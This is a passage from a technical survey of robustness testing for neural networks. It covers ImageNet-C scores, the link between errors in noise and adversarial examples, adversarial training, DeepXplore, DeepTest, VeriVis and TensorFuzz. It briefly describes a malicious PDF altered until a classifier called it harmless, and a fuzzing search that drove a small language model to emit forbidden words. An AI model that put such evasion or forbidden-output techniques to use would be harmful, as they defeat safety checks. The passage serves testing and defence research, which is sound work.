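$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had these values:

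| Category | Corruption error of ResNet-50, in % |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic distortion 85, pixelation 77, JPEG compression 77 |

The fog value means that ResNet-50 made 66 errors on foggy pictures for every 100 that AlexNet made. The 15 rounded values average about 77%, and the published mCE is 76.7%.

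ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged photographs, 23.9% against 43.5%, so its lower error rate on damaged ones does not by itself show greater robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much damage raised each network's error rate above its rate on undamaged photographs, again relative to AlexNet. ResNet-50 scored 105%, meaning that damage raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. They concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two designs. Some larger networks did better, including ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%.

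Later in 2019, Xie, Tan and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, reported 59.4% for EfficientNet-B7, then the most accurate ImageNet network trained without extra data, and 52.9% for the same network when trained with adversarial examples. All of these scores are now out of date, since the newest of the networks is from 2019.

Scores also depend on how the test images are stored. The public ImageNet-C images were saved as lightly compressed JPEGs after the noise was added. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network they had trained on noisy images. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory but 10% accurate on the public files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Two mCE values are therefore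 comparable only if both groups tested in the same way.

### What errors in noise imply about attacks

The linear classifier in the first section passed every feasible random test but failed the first time it was attacked. Ford and colleagues instead asked how far away the nearest adversarial example can be when a network does make errors in random noise.

Let $x_0$ be a correctly classified image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise adds an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value. Distance means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

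1. Assume that the inputs the network gets wrong are all those on the far side of a flat boundary. They then form a half-space, whose nearest point lies at some distance $d$ from $x_0$.
2. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. This part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is.
3. The error rate in noise is therefore $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $t$.
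4. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With an error rate of 1% and $\sigma=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise is much larger, with a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. This length is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values and about 39 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). A tester who sees one error in a hundred at distance 39 can infer that an attacker would find one about 170 times closer. If the attacker spreads a distance of 0.23 evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, each value changes by only about one brightness level out of 255.

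The formula also applies to the earlier linear classifier, whose boundary is at distance 1. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$, its error rate would be $\Phi(-10)$, or about $10^{-23}$, which is far too low to observe in testing.

The argument assumes that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged, and the exact formula holds only for a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for an error region of any shape. If the error rate in noise, $\mu$, is below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. For a given error rate, this median distance is largest when the error region is a half-space.

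The theorem does not cover the original image, which can be much farther from an error than the noisy images are. Suppose a network classifies every version of a CIFAR-10 photograph correctly up to a distance of 5.71 and wrongly beyond it. Nearly all noise vectors with $\sigma=0.1$ have lengths close to 5.54, and about 1% are longer than 5.71, so the error rate is again 1%. Most noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the original photograph is 5.71 away from one. Whether errors in noise imply attacks on clean photographs therefore depends on the shape of real decision boundaries, which has to be determined empirically.

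To test the half-space formula, Ford and colleagues found, for each test image, the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it the most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted.

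Individual images can fall far from the formula's prediction. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with $\sigma=0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The formula is therefore less useful as a safety margin for one image than as an explanation of why adversarial examples are so close in general.

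Handwritten digits are an exception. The network by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had broken within its perturbation limit was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4%. Images of digits are almost entirely black and white, and the network had apparently learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes without moving a flat decision boundary further away.

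Ford and colleagues tested several published defences in Gaussian noise, all of which work only by obfuscating the gradient, including one that reduces pixel values to fewer levels. None was more accurate than an undefended network. A noise test is practical for people who build defences because it needs no attack and no gradient, and it would have exposed all of these with little effort. Failing it is a good warning sign but doesn't prove that a defence is useless, since the robust digit network would have failed the same test.

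### Adversarial training under noise and fog

If the boundaries are roughly flat, training that pushes them away from clean images should also reduce errors on noisy images, and training on noise should make attacks harder. Ford and colleagues found both effects on CIFAR-10, although adversarial training helped more against attacks and training on Gaussian noise helped more on noisy images.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared four training methods by testing the resulting models on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 images. One of the methods, AutoAugment, uses a mixture of image transformations selected by an algorithm for ordinary accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark contains them.

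| Accuracy in % | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average over all corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| mCE (ordinary training = 100) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

The last two rows show that adversarial training raises the average accuracy but also worsens the mCE. The mCE divides by the errors of the ordinary network, so it gives most weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. In fog, adversarial training raises the error rate from 10% to 27%, a factor of 2.7. In shot noise, it roughly halves the error rate, from 32% to 17%. In the mCE, one increase by a factor of 2.7 outweighs several halvings, even though the changes in accuracy are of similar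 size. Whether adversarial training "improves corruption robustness" therefore depends on which of the two measures is used.

About half of the 17-point accuracy gap in fog is already present on undamaged photographs, where the adversarially trained network is 9 points less accurate. The rest comes from its greater sensitivity to the corruption, which increases with severity. Under the strongest contrast corruption, Ford and colleagues measured 55.3% accuracy for the adversarially trained network and 85.7% for an ordinary one.

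Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by breaking images into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness across a picture, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Noise has much more of its energy in the high frequencies than natural photographs do, whereas fog and reduced contrast mostly affect the low ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training and noise training both teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on the coarse picture, which fog damages.

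They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time, all of the same total strength. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The two other networks were much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less so at the lowest. Under strong noise that contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. Putting a filter that removes fine detail in front of an ordinary network similarly improved accuracy in noise and reduced it in fog.

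Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, which should have helped in fog if only frequency mattered, but accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They think low frequencies may be harder to ignore because they carry most of the information in natural photographs.

Results on ImageNet looked worse. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, again mainly in fog and reduced contrast, and notes the conflict with the CIFAR-10 results. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the perturbation budget. Earlier studies had taken robust networks off the shelf, and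 the developers of those networks had chosen the budget with attackers in mind. Kireev and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 design with different budgets:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 73.8% |

Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget makes a network more resistant to attack but lowers its accuracy on clean images, and its accuracy on corrupted images falls as well. The best budget for corrupted images is therefore much smaller than the standard one for security. Even with the smaller budget, accuracy under fog and contrast changes remained lower than with ordinary training.

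Kireev and colleagues obtained a slightly better result, 83.4%, by adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 0.1, even though the corruptions are about ten times larger. The half-space picture offers an explanation, since moving a flat boundary away from the clean image also reduces the share of distant points beyond it. They also found that training with noise of a fixed strength has a weakness. In high dimensions such noise nearly always has the same length, so a network trained only on noisy images learns to handle that length and does worse on both weaker and stronger noise. Mixing clean images into half of each batch raised the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training did not have this problem, because it searches for the worst change anywhere within the budget.

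These gains shrink on larger pictures. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, adversarial training with the best perturbation budgets raised accuracy under corruption only from 47.5% to 48.4%. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each picture without using attacks, reached 59.3% in its strongest version. Kireev and colleagues raised this to 61.1% by adding their own form of adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal layers as well as the pixels. Adversarial training can therefore add a little robustness in ordinary use, but a developer who cares only about blur and weather would start with varied training pictures.

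### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Xie and colleagues had used attacks for a purpose even further from security. Their method, AdvProp, treats adversarial examples as additional training pictures, with the aim of raising accuracy on ordinary photographs. The loss has one term for each kind:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\max_{D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x'),y\big).$$

Earlier attempts to train large networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images had usually lowered accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales its inputs by the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so a shared mean and variance fits neither. AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of these layers, one for each kind of image.

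1. For each batch of clean pictures, PGD constructs attacked versions, using the network with its second set of normalisation layers.
2. The clean pictures pass through the first set and the attacked pictures through the second. All other layers are shared.
3. The developer adds the two losses and adjusts the weights.
4. After training, the developer discards the second set, so the finished network is no larger or slower than before.

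For ResNet-50, ordinary training on the mixture lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% and lowered its corruption error on ImageNet-C from 59.4% to 52.9%. The separate layers mattered less for ordinary accuracy in this large network, since training on the mixture without them already gave 85.1%. Xie and colleagues used a budget of at most 4/255 in that comparison, while earlier work had used 16/255, and they think weaker attacks and stronger networks explain why the mixture no longer reduced accuracy without separate layers. This agrees with a later finding by Kireev and colleagues, who also came within 0.2 points of AdvProp's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with a small budget and no second set of layers.

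Like other adversarial training, AdvProp adds computing time. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) redesigns the slow steps to reduce this time, after finding that running the original method for fewer rounds loses much of its performance.

### Simulated corruptions and new photographs

A network may cope with every simulated corruption, such as artificial fog, and still fail on photographs from a new source. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested how well performance on simulated corruptions predicts performance under *natural distribution shifts*, in which the pictures differ from the training data but nobody has altered them. They ran 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. The natural ones included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by the original procedure; ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied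 scenes; and frames from videos.

More accurate networks nearly always do better on new photographs too, so a higher score there doesn't prove greater robustness. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a network's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on the standard one, using networks without any special robustness training. They then defined *effective robustness* as the amount by which a network exceeds this prediction:

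$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Most methods for improving robustness had a $\rho$ close to zero on natural shifts. Performance on simulated corruptions and attacks was at best a weak predictor of effective robustness. Only training on larger and more varied image datasets helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, for example, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

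Xie and colleagues also tested AdvProp on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. AdvProp raised accuracy by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A and 0.7 points on ImageNet. Moving from EfficientNet-B5 to B7, two ordinary networks of the same family, raises accuracy by 8.3 and 0.8 points, so AdvProp's gain on natural photographs is about what its higher ordinary accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-C, however, AdvProp lowers the mCE by 6.5 points, while moving from B5 to B7 lowers it by 2.9. This is a rough comparison between a few networks, but it fits the finding by Taori and colleagues that the extra robustness appears on simulated damage and not on new photographs.

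*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) finds that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others, and proposes three criteria for choosing them. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hendrycks and others in which better performance on simulated blur carried over to photographs with real blur.

The second reply seems to me the more important one, because it compares simulated corruptions with real ones of the same kind. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet differ from ImageNet in how people collected and arranged the pictures, and there is little reason to expect training on simulated fog to help with an unfamiliar background. The results of Taori and colleagues are strong evidence against using ImageNet-C to measure robustness in general, but much weaker evidence against using simulated blur to predict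 errors under real blur. A developer would still have to check that prediction on real pictures.

Adversarial training did help with one natural shift. Taori and colleagues took short runs of video frames that look almost identical to people and scored each network on the frame it handled worst in each run. This resembles an adversarial attack, but with natural changes instead of constructed ones. On two video collections, adversarially trained networks beat the accuracy predicted from their performance on ordinary images by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. However, they had lost so much accuracy on ordinary images that the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on these frames than the same network with ordinary training.

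## Software testing adopts the attacker's gradient in DeepXplore

ImageNet-C damages every photograph in the same fifteen ways, regardless of the tested network's weaknesses. An attacker's gradient leads to a particular network's weaknesses, but the resulting images don't look like anything a camera would record. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) combined the two approaches in a program that follows a gradient towards inputs on which a network fails, but changes inputs only in realistic ways, such as darkening the whole scene. They presented it at an operating systems conference, and most of the program apart from the gradient comes from software testing.

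### Networks that check one another

A program that generates thousands of test images needs an automatic oracle, because labeling them all by hand would take too long. Compiler developers solve a similar problem with *differential testing*: they give the same source program to several compilers, and if the compiled programs behave differently, at least one compiler has a bug. Pei and colleagues did this with three networks trained for the same task. If two of them classify a picture as a car and the third classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong, so the test can detect an error without a label.

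Suppose that all the networks assign a starting image $x$, the *seed*, to class $c$. Let $F_k(x)[c]$ be the probability that network $k$ gives to that class. The program picks one network $j$ at random to become the dissenter. It also picks a neuron $n$, with output $f_n(x)$, that no test has activated so far. It then changes $x$ to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

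The sum increases as the other networks give $c$ a higher probability, the middle term increases as network $j$ gives $c$ a lower probability, and the last term increases as the chosen neuron becomes more active. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. If three networks each give "car" a probability of 0.9 and $\lambda_1=1$, the first two terms add up to 0.9. If a darker version of the picture gets 0.8 from each of the other two networks and 0.3 from network $j$, they add up to 1.3, so the search moves towards the darker version.

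1. The program computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the input, leaving the weights fixed.
2. It alters the gradient so that the next step obeys the rules for realistic changes.
3. It moves the input a step in that direction.
4. If network $j$ now disagrees with the others, it saves the input, records which neurons were active and goes on to the next seed. Otherwise it picks another inactive neuron and repeats the steps.

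The search ends when the saved inputs reach the desired *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons they have activated. Pei and colleagues modelled this measure on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Ordinary code coverage is useless here because ten random inputs ran every line of code in all the networks they examined. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the neuron term reduced disagreements each time, from 871 to 776 in the first run. Researchers dispute whether adding it makes a set of tests better.

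The gradient comes from attack research. Without the sum and the neuron term, the expression would describe an ordinary attack on network $j$. Pei and colleagues also took their rules for changing PDF files from earlier work on evading malware detectors. Differential testing, coverage, and the practice of feeding failures back into development come from software engineering.

In an attack, a small perturbation budget keeps the original label valid. DeepXplore allows visible changes and instead treats the continued agreement of the other networks as evidence that the label still applies. This evidence is weaker than a person's judgement, but it allows DeepXplore to test much larger changes.

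### Darker scenes and altered malware

Pei and colleagues wrote three rules for images. The first changes the lighting by making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, depending on the average gradient. The second confines all changes to one small rectangle, to imitate an object blocking part of the camera. The third allows only small dark patches, which imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions, but may not remove any. It doesn't change the app's code, so malware keeps its harmful behavior.

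DeepXplore tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, starting from 2,000 randomly chosen seed inputs per dataset. The image tests in this table used only the lighting rule.

| Dataset | Disagreements found, by dissenting network |
|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Road scenes from a Udacity self-driving contest | 1,720 to 1,930 |
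| PDF files, harmless and malicious | 789 to 1,253 |
| Android apps, harmless and malicious | 2,000 for each network |

Running on a laptop, DeepXplore took about a second on average to find a failure. In one road scene, a network correctly steered left, but in a slightly darker version of the scene it steered right, into the guardrail. Another network classified a malicious PDF as harmless after DeepXplore raised the file's recorded number of actions from 0 to 21 and changed other features.

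For ImageNet, the table shows that changing only the brightness can make the networks disagree on almost any photograph, but it doesn't show how large the change had to be. The lighting rule restricts the kind of change but not its total size. The published algorithm's only limit on size is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so a scene could go almost black. The table also doesn't show how often a camera would record such a scene, so readers can't derive a failure rate from it.

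Differential testing misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because developers usually build and train networks independently. But attackers who cannot see a network's weights often compute the attack on a substitute network, which works because separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes. Three networks trained on the same photographs are therefore less independent than three compilers written by different teams.

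DeepXplore can fail to find disagreements between nearly identical networks because there are few to find. Pei and colleagues trained pairs of small digit networks that differed in one respect. When the training sets differed by a single example out of 60,000, the program found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 examples, it needed 257 steps on average. Adding one filter to each convolutional layer had a larger effect than either change to the training data, reducing the search to about 70 steps.

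### What retraining gained

For a neural network, the nearest equivalent to fixing a bug is adding the inputs that caused failures to its training data. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated digits to the 60,000 originals, labelled the new ones by majority vote among the networks, and trained three small networks for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with 100 random or 100 adversarial images.

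The accuracy gain of "up to 3%" in the paper's summary is relative to retraining with other kinds of extra data, and was measured only on handwritten digits. The three networks already scored 98.3% to 99.0% on ordinary test digits, so retraining could add at most 1.7 points on that test. A 3-point lead requires a less accurate starting network, a harder test set or a rival method that lowered accuracy. The experiment gives no evidence that retraining would repair a driving network.

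Disagreement between networks can also expose bad training data. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s and trained a second network on the altered set. They generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the corrupted one as 1, then searched the training set for the most similar images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. The method requires a network trained on clean data, which a developer who suspects their training data may not have.

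### Rain, fog and a tolerance for steering

Rain and snow are hard to include in this kind of search because it is difficult to compute a gradient for them, as a 2019 version of *DeepXplore* acknowledges. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used coverage without the gradient. They tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity contest. Each receives pictures from a car's camera and outputs a steering angle.

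DeepTest can change a picture in nine ways. It can alter the brightness or contrast, blur the picture, shift, scale, shear or rotate it, or add fog or rain with Photoshop filters. The program applies two random changes to a picture and checks whether any new neurons become active. If so, it keeps the new picture as a starting point and tries the same two changes first on the next attempt. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another picture. From 100 road scenes, this search produced 254 pictures that activated 88% of the neurons in one part of Chauffeur. Systematically applying seven kinds of change without the search produced 7,000 pictures, which activated 75%.

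DeepTest checks one network at a time, so it cannot use disagreement as its oracle. It uses a metamorphic relation instead: a little rain or blur should leave the steering angle roughly the same. For picture $i$, let $\hat\theta_i$ be the angle that the human driver chose and $\theta_{ti}$ the network's angle for the changed picture. The relation is

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{oi})^2,$$

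where $\theta_{oi}$ is the network's angle for the original picture. The squared error on a changed picture may be at most $\lambda$ times the average squared error on ordinary ones. A tester who chooses a small $\lambda$ gets many false alarms, and one who chooses a large $\lambda$ misses real errors.

Strictly, a metamorphic relation compares two outputs of the same system. This one compares an output with the human driver's steering, which the contest data include, so a tester with unlabelled pictures could not use it in this form.

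Tian and colleagues used $\lambda=5$ for their main results, which is more permissive than it sounds. They scaled the steering angles so that 1 equals 25 degrees, the largest angle in the data, and measured an average squared error of 0.05 for Rambo. If that figure is in the same units, the relation permits an error of up to $\sqrt{5\times0.05}=0.5$, or 12.5 degrees. The reported errors are therefore serious, but a car that steers 10 degrees wrong in the rain would pass the test.

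At this setting, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Combinations found by the coverage search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |

Almost two thirds of the 6,339 errors come from one network, Rambo, in simulated fog. The fog errors are also large, since 2,801 of them remain when $\lambda$ is raised to 10, while the rain errors fall from 741 to 63. For a developer, the useful finding is that Rambo steers badly in fog, because most of the total is that one weakness counted repeatedly. Tian and colleagues checked the reported images and judged 130 to be false alarms, where the steering was safe.

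The count for simple changes depends on a further filter. Rotating a road scene by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, in which case the relation no longer applies. Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors only for settings at which the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original pictures. This removes many false alarms but can also hide the worst weaknesses. If a network steered badly in almost every brightened picture, its average error would rise and the filter would exclude brightening altogether.

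Retraining showed a clearer benefit here than in the digit experiment. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with two thirds of the foggy and rainy pictures added to its training data, then tested it on the remaining third. Its average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original pictures. Because the training and test pictures had the same Photoshop fog, the result doesn't show whether the network would steer better in real fog.

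### Every rotation of one photograph

DeepXplore and DeepTest can find errors but cannot show that none remain. For some changes to an image, a tester can check every possible result. A photograph can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but this produces only finitely many distinct images, because the program rounds pixel positions to a grid. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact in VeriVis, a tool that checks every distinct image a given change can produce.

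After a rotation by angle $a$, a pixel that started 100 places to the right of the centre has a height of $100\sin a$, which the program rounds to a whole number. The rounded height stays at 0 until $100\sin a$ reaches 0.5, at about 0.29 degrees, and then stays at 1 until about 0.86 degrees. Every pixel has its own list of angles at which its rounded position changes. Between two neighbouring angles on the combined list, no pixel moves, so all rotations in that interval give the same picture and the tester needs to try only one. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, the tester needs at most 95,496 angles. At a tenth of a second per picture, testing them all takes less than three hours.

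The same approach would be infeasible against the standard attack on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 different levels, which gives about $10^{3{,}780}$ pictures. Ruling them all out requires a mathematical proof about the network itself, and the same group later built ReluVal to produce such proofs. VeriVis, by contrast, doesn't need the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could also run it on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai.

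For a classifier, VeriVis checks that the top answer for each changed picture is among the network's $k$ most likely answers for the original. For a steering network, it checks that the angle changes by no more than a fixed tolerance. Neither check uses a human label, so both are metamorphic relations in the strict sense, and a network that mistakes a lorry for open sky at every angle still passes.

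Across fifteen vision systems and twelve kinds of change, VeriVis verified an average of 31.7% of the images it tested. For the other images, it found at least one change that broke the relation. It found up to 64.8 times as many violations as existing gradient-based methods, but this ratio is hard to interpret because hundreds of neighbouring angles may reveal the same weakness, and an attacker needs only one of them. The verified share is more informative because the search was exhaustive for those images, though it still measures only local robustness.

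Pei and colleagues later proposed testing defences on such exhaustive sets as well as with attacks designed to find one failure quickly. They reported that these tests had exposed problems in some earlier robust training methods.

### Fuzzing comes to attack research

Attack researchers also borrowed ideas from software testing. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped invent the fast gradient sign method, and Augustus Odena, then his colleague at Google Brain, adapted *fuzzing*, a standard way to find bugs in software by feeding it randomly altered inputs. The most successful fuzzers are guided by coverage. When an altered input makes the program run a new part of its code, they keep that input and alter it further, gradually reaching code that random inputs would rarely reach.

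A neural network performs almost the same operations on every input, so code coverage offers no guidance. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, looked at the values inside the network instead. If $a(x)$ is the list of outputs from a chosen layer, an altered input $x'$ counts as new when

$$\min_{i}\,\lVert a(x')-a(x_i)\rVert>L,$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs kept so far and $L$ is a distance that the tester sets. They preferred this to neuron coverage because a few examples are often enough to activate nearly every neuron, after which the measure has nothing left to reward.

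TensorFuzz uses no gradient, and one of its targets is an error for which a gradient would be hard to define. Some calculations, such as dividing zero by zero, produce a value called "not a number". No scale measures how close an ordinary output is to this value, so a gradient search has no quantity to increase. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless formula for the loss. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset produced "not a number". TensorFuzz found an image that did in each of ten runs, while a random search of 100,000 images found none in any of its ten runs.

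TensorFuzz also compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, as developers do to make networks run faster on phones. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. Changing each pixel by at most 0.4, TensorFuzz found a disagreement near 70% of the images tried, while random search with the same number of changes found none. The experiment combines differential testing, the software testing practice of comparing two versions of a program, with a perturbation budget, the limit that research on adversarial examples sets on changes to an input.

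The developer of a compressed network could use the result directly, since the ordinary test set revealed no difference between the two versions. The result doesn't show that the smaller network is less accurate, because either version may be wrong. It also doesn't measure how often users would notice the difference.

The third experiment used a small language model trained to generate text in Shakespeare's style one character at a time. Odena and Goodfellow listed ten forbidden words and searched for opening text that would make the model produce them. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz found text that produced six of the words, while random search found text that produced one. Recent work on fuzzing neural networks includes *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

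### Inputs that nobody could label

All these tools share a weakness with the attacks they borrow from. They search for inputs that make a network fail, and the easiest way to cause a failure may be to destroy the picture. If a tester darkens a photograph until nothing is visible, three networks may well give three different answers without any of them misreading the picture.

Odena and Goodfellow stayed close to real images for this reason, and wrote that disagreements about "out-of-domain garbage data with no true class" are less interesting. The changes they allow are still large, though. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white stroke can darken to 0.6 while its black background lightens to 0.4, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast.

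A meaningless picture can still matter for safety, because a camera may go dark. The car should then recognise that it has left its operational design domain and stop, but a network that answers confidently on a black picture gives no such warning. Testing for this failure measures whether the system detects unusable inputs, which is different from measuring whether it misclassifies a lorry.

Keeping changes small keeps inputs valid but excludes most of the interesting ones. One alternative is to search outside pixel space. Almost all arrangements of pixels look like static, but a *generative model* can learn roughly where to find the tiny fraction that are recognisable digits or photographs. The 2019 version of *DeepXplore* mentions research that uses such models to imitate complex changes, such as snow or rain, while still giving the search a gradient to follow. One common kind, the variational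 autoencoder, consists of two networks trained together. The encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called its *latent vector*, and the decoder $G$ turns such a list back into an image. Training makes $G(E(x))$ resemble $x$ and arranges the latent vectors so that points between them also decode to plausible images.

A tester can then search for a vector $z'$ whose decoded image $G(z')$ causes a chosen behavior in the classifier $f$, such as nearly equal scores for two classes. The search makes small changes to the vector, decodes each result, runs the classifier on the image and keeps the changes that bring it closer to that behavior. A small change to the latent vector might slant the strokes of a handwritten 4 or close the gap at its top, whereas a small change to the pixels might add faint noise.

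In the last example, a 4 with a closed top may look like a 9, so a plausible image can still have lost its original label. Searching the latent space makes tests more believable but risks missing unfamiliar situations, because the decoder can only produce the kinds of image it has learned from. If the training photographs contain no white trailer against a bright sky, the generative model is unlikely to generate one, although safety testers want rare scenes like this.

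A tester can also write a program that estimates whether a generated image resembles the training data, but its results may differ from people's judgments. Suppose the program accepts 80 of 100 generated images, and people disagree with it on 20 of the 100. If the program accepted all 20 of those images, people would accept only 60. Some of those 60 images may also no longer match their original labels.

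These figures leave considerable doubt about the number of usable tests. If the 78% agreement applied to all the generated inputs, people might accept as few as 62% of them, because the 84% that the program considers valid could include up to 22 percentage points of images that people would reject. Some of the accepted images would also have the wrong label. A tester who reports a thousand failures without having people check a sample may have found far fewer usable ones.

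## The dispute over neuron coverage

DeepXplore stopped searching for new tests once its tests had activated a chosen share of the network's neurons. It needed a rule like this because when a search stops finding failures, the network may be good, or the tests may all be alike.

### What testers want from a coverage measure

In ordinary software, code coverage shows programmers which lines their tests have not run. These lines are a definite gap in testing because the tests cannot reveal faults in them, but the lines that the tests do run may still be wrong.

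*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes two uses for coverage measures. Testers can use them to judge how thorough their tests are and to guide a program that generates new tests. Both uses assume that testers are more likely to find errors if they explore more of a model's behaviour.

Almost any input runs all of a network's code, so testers look at the neurons' outputs instead. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests and $t$ a threshold, *neuron coverage* is

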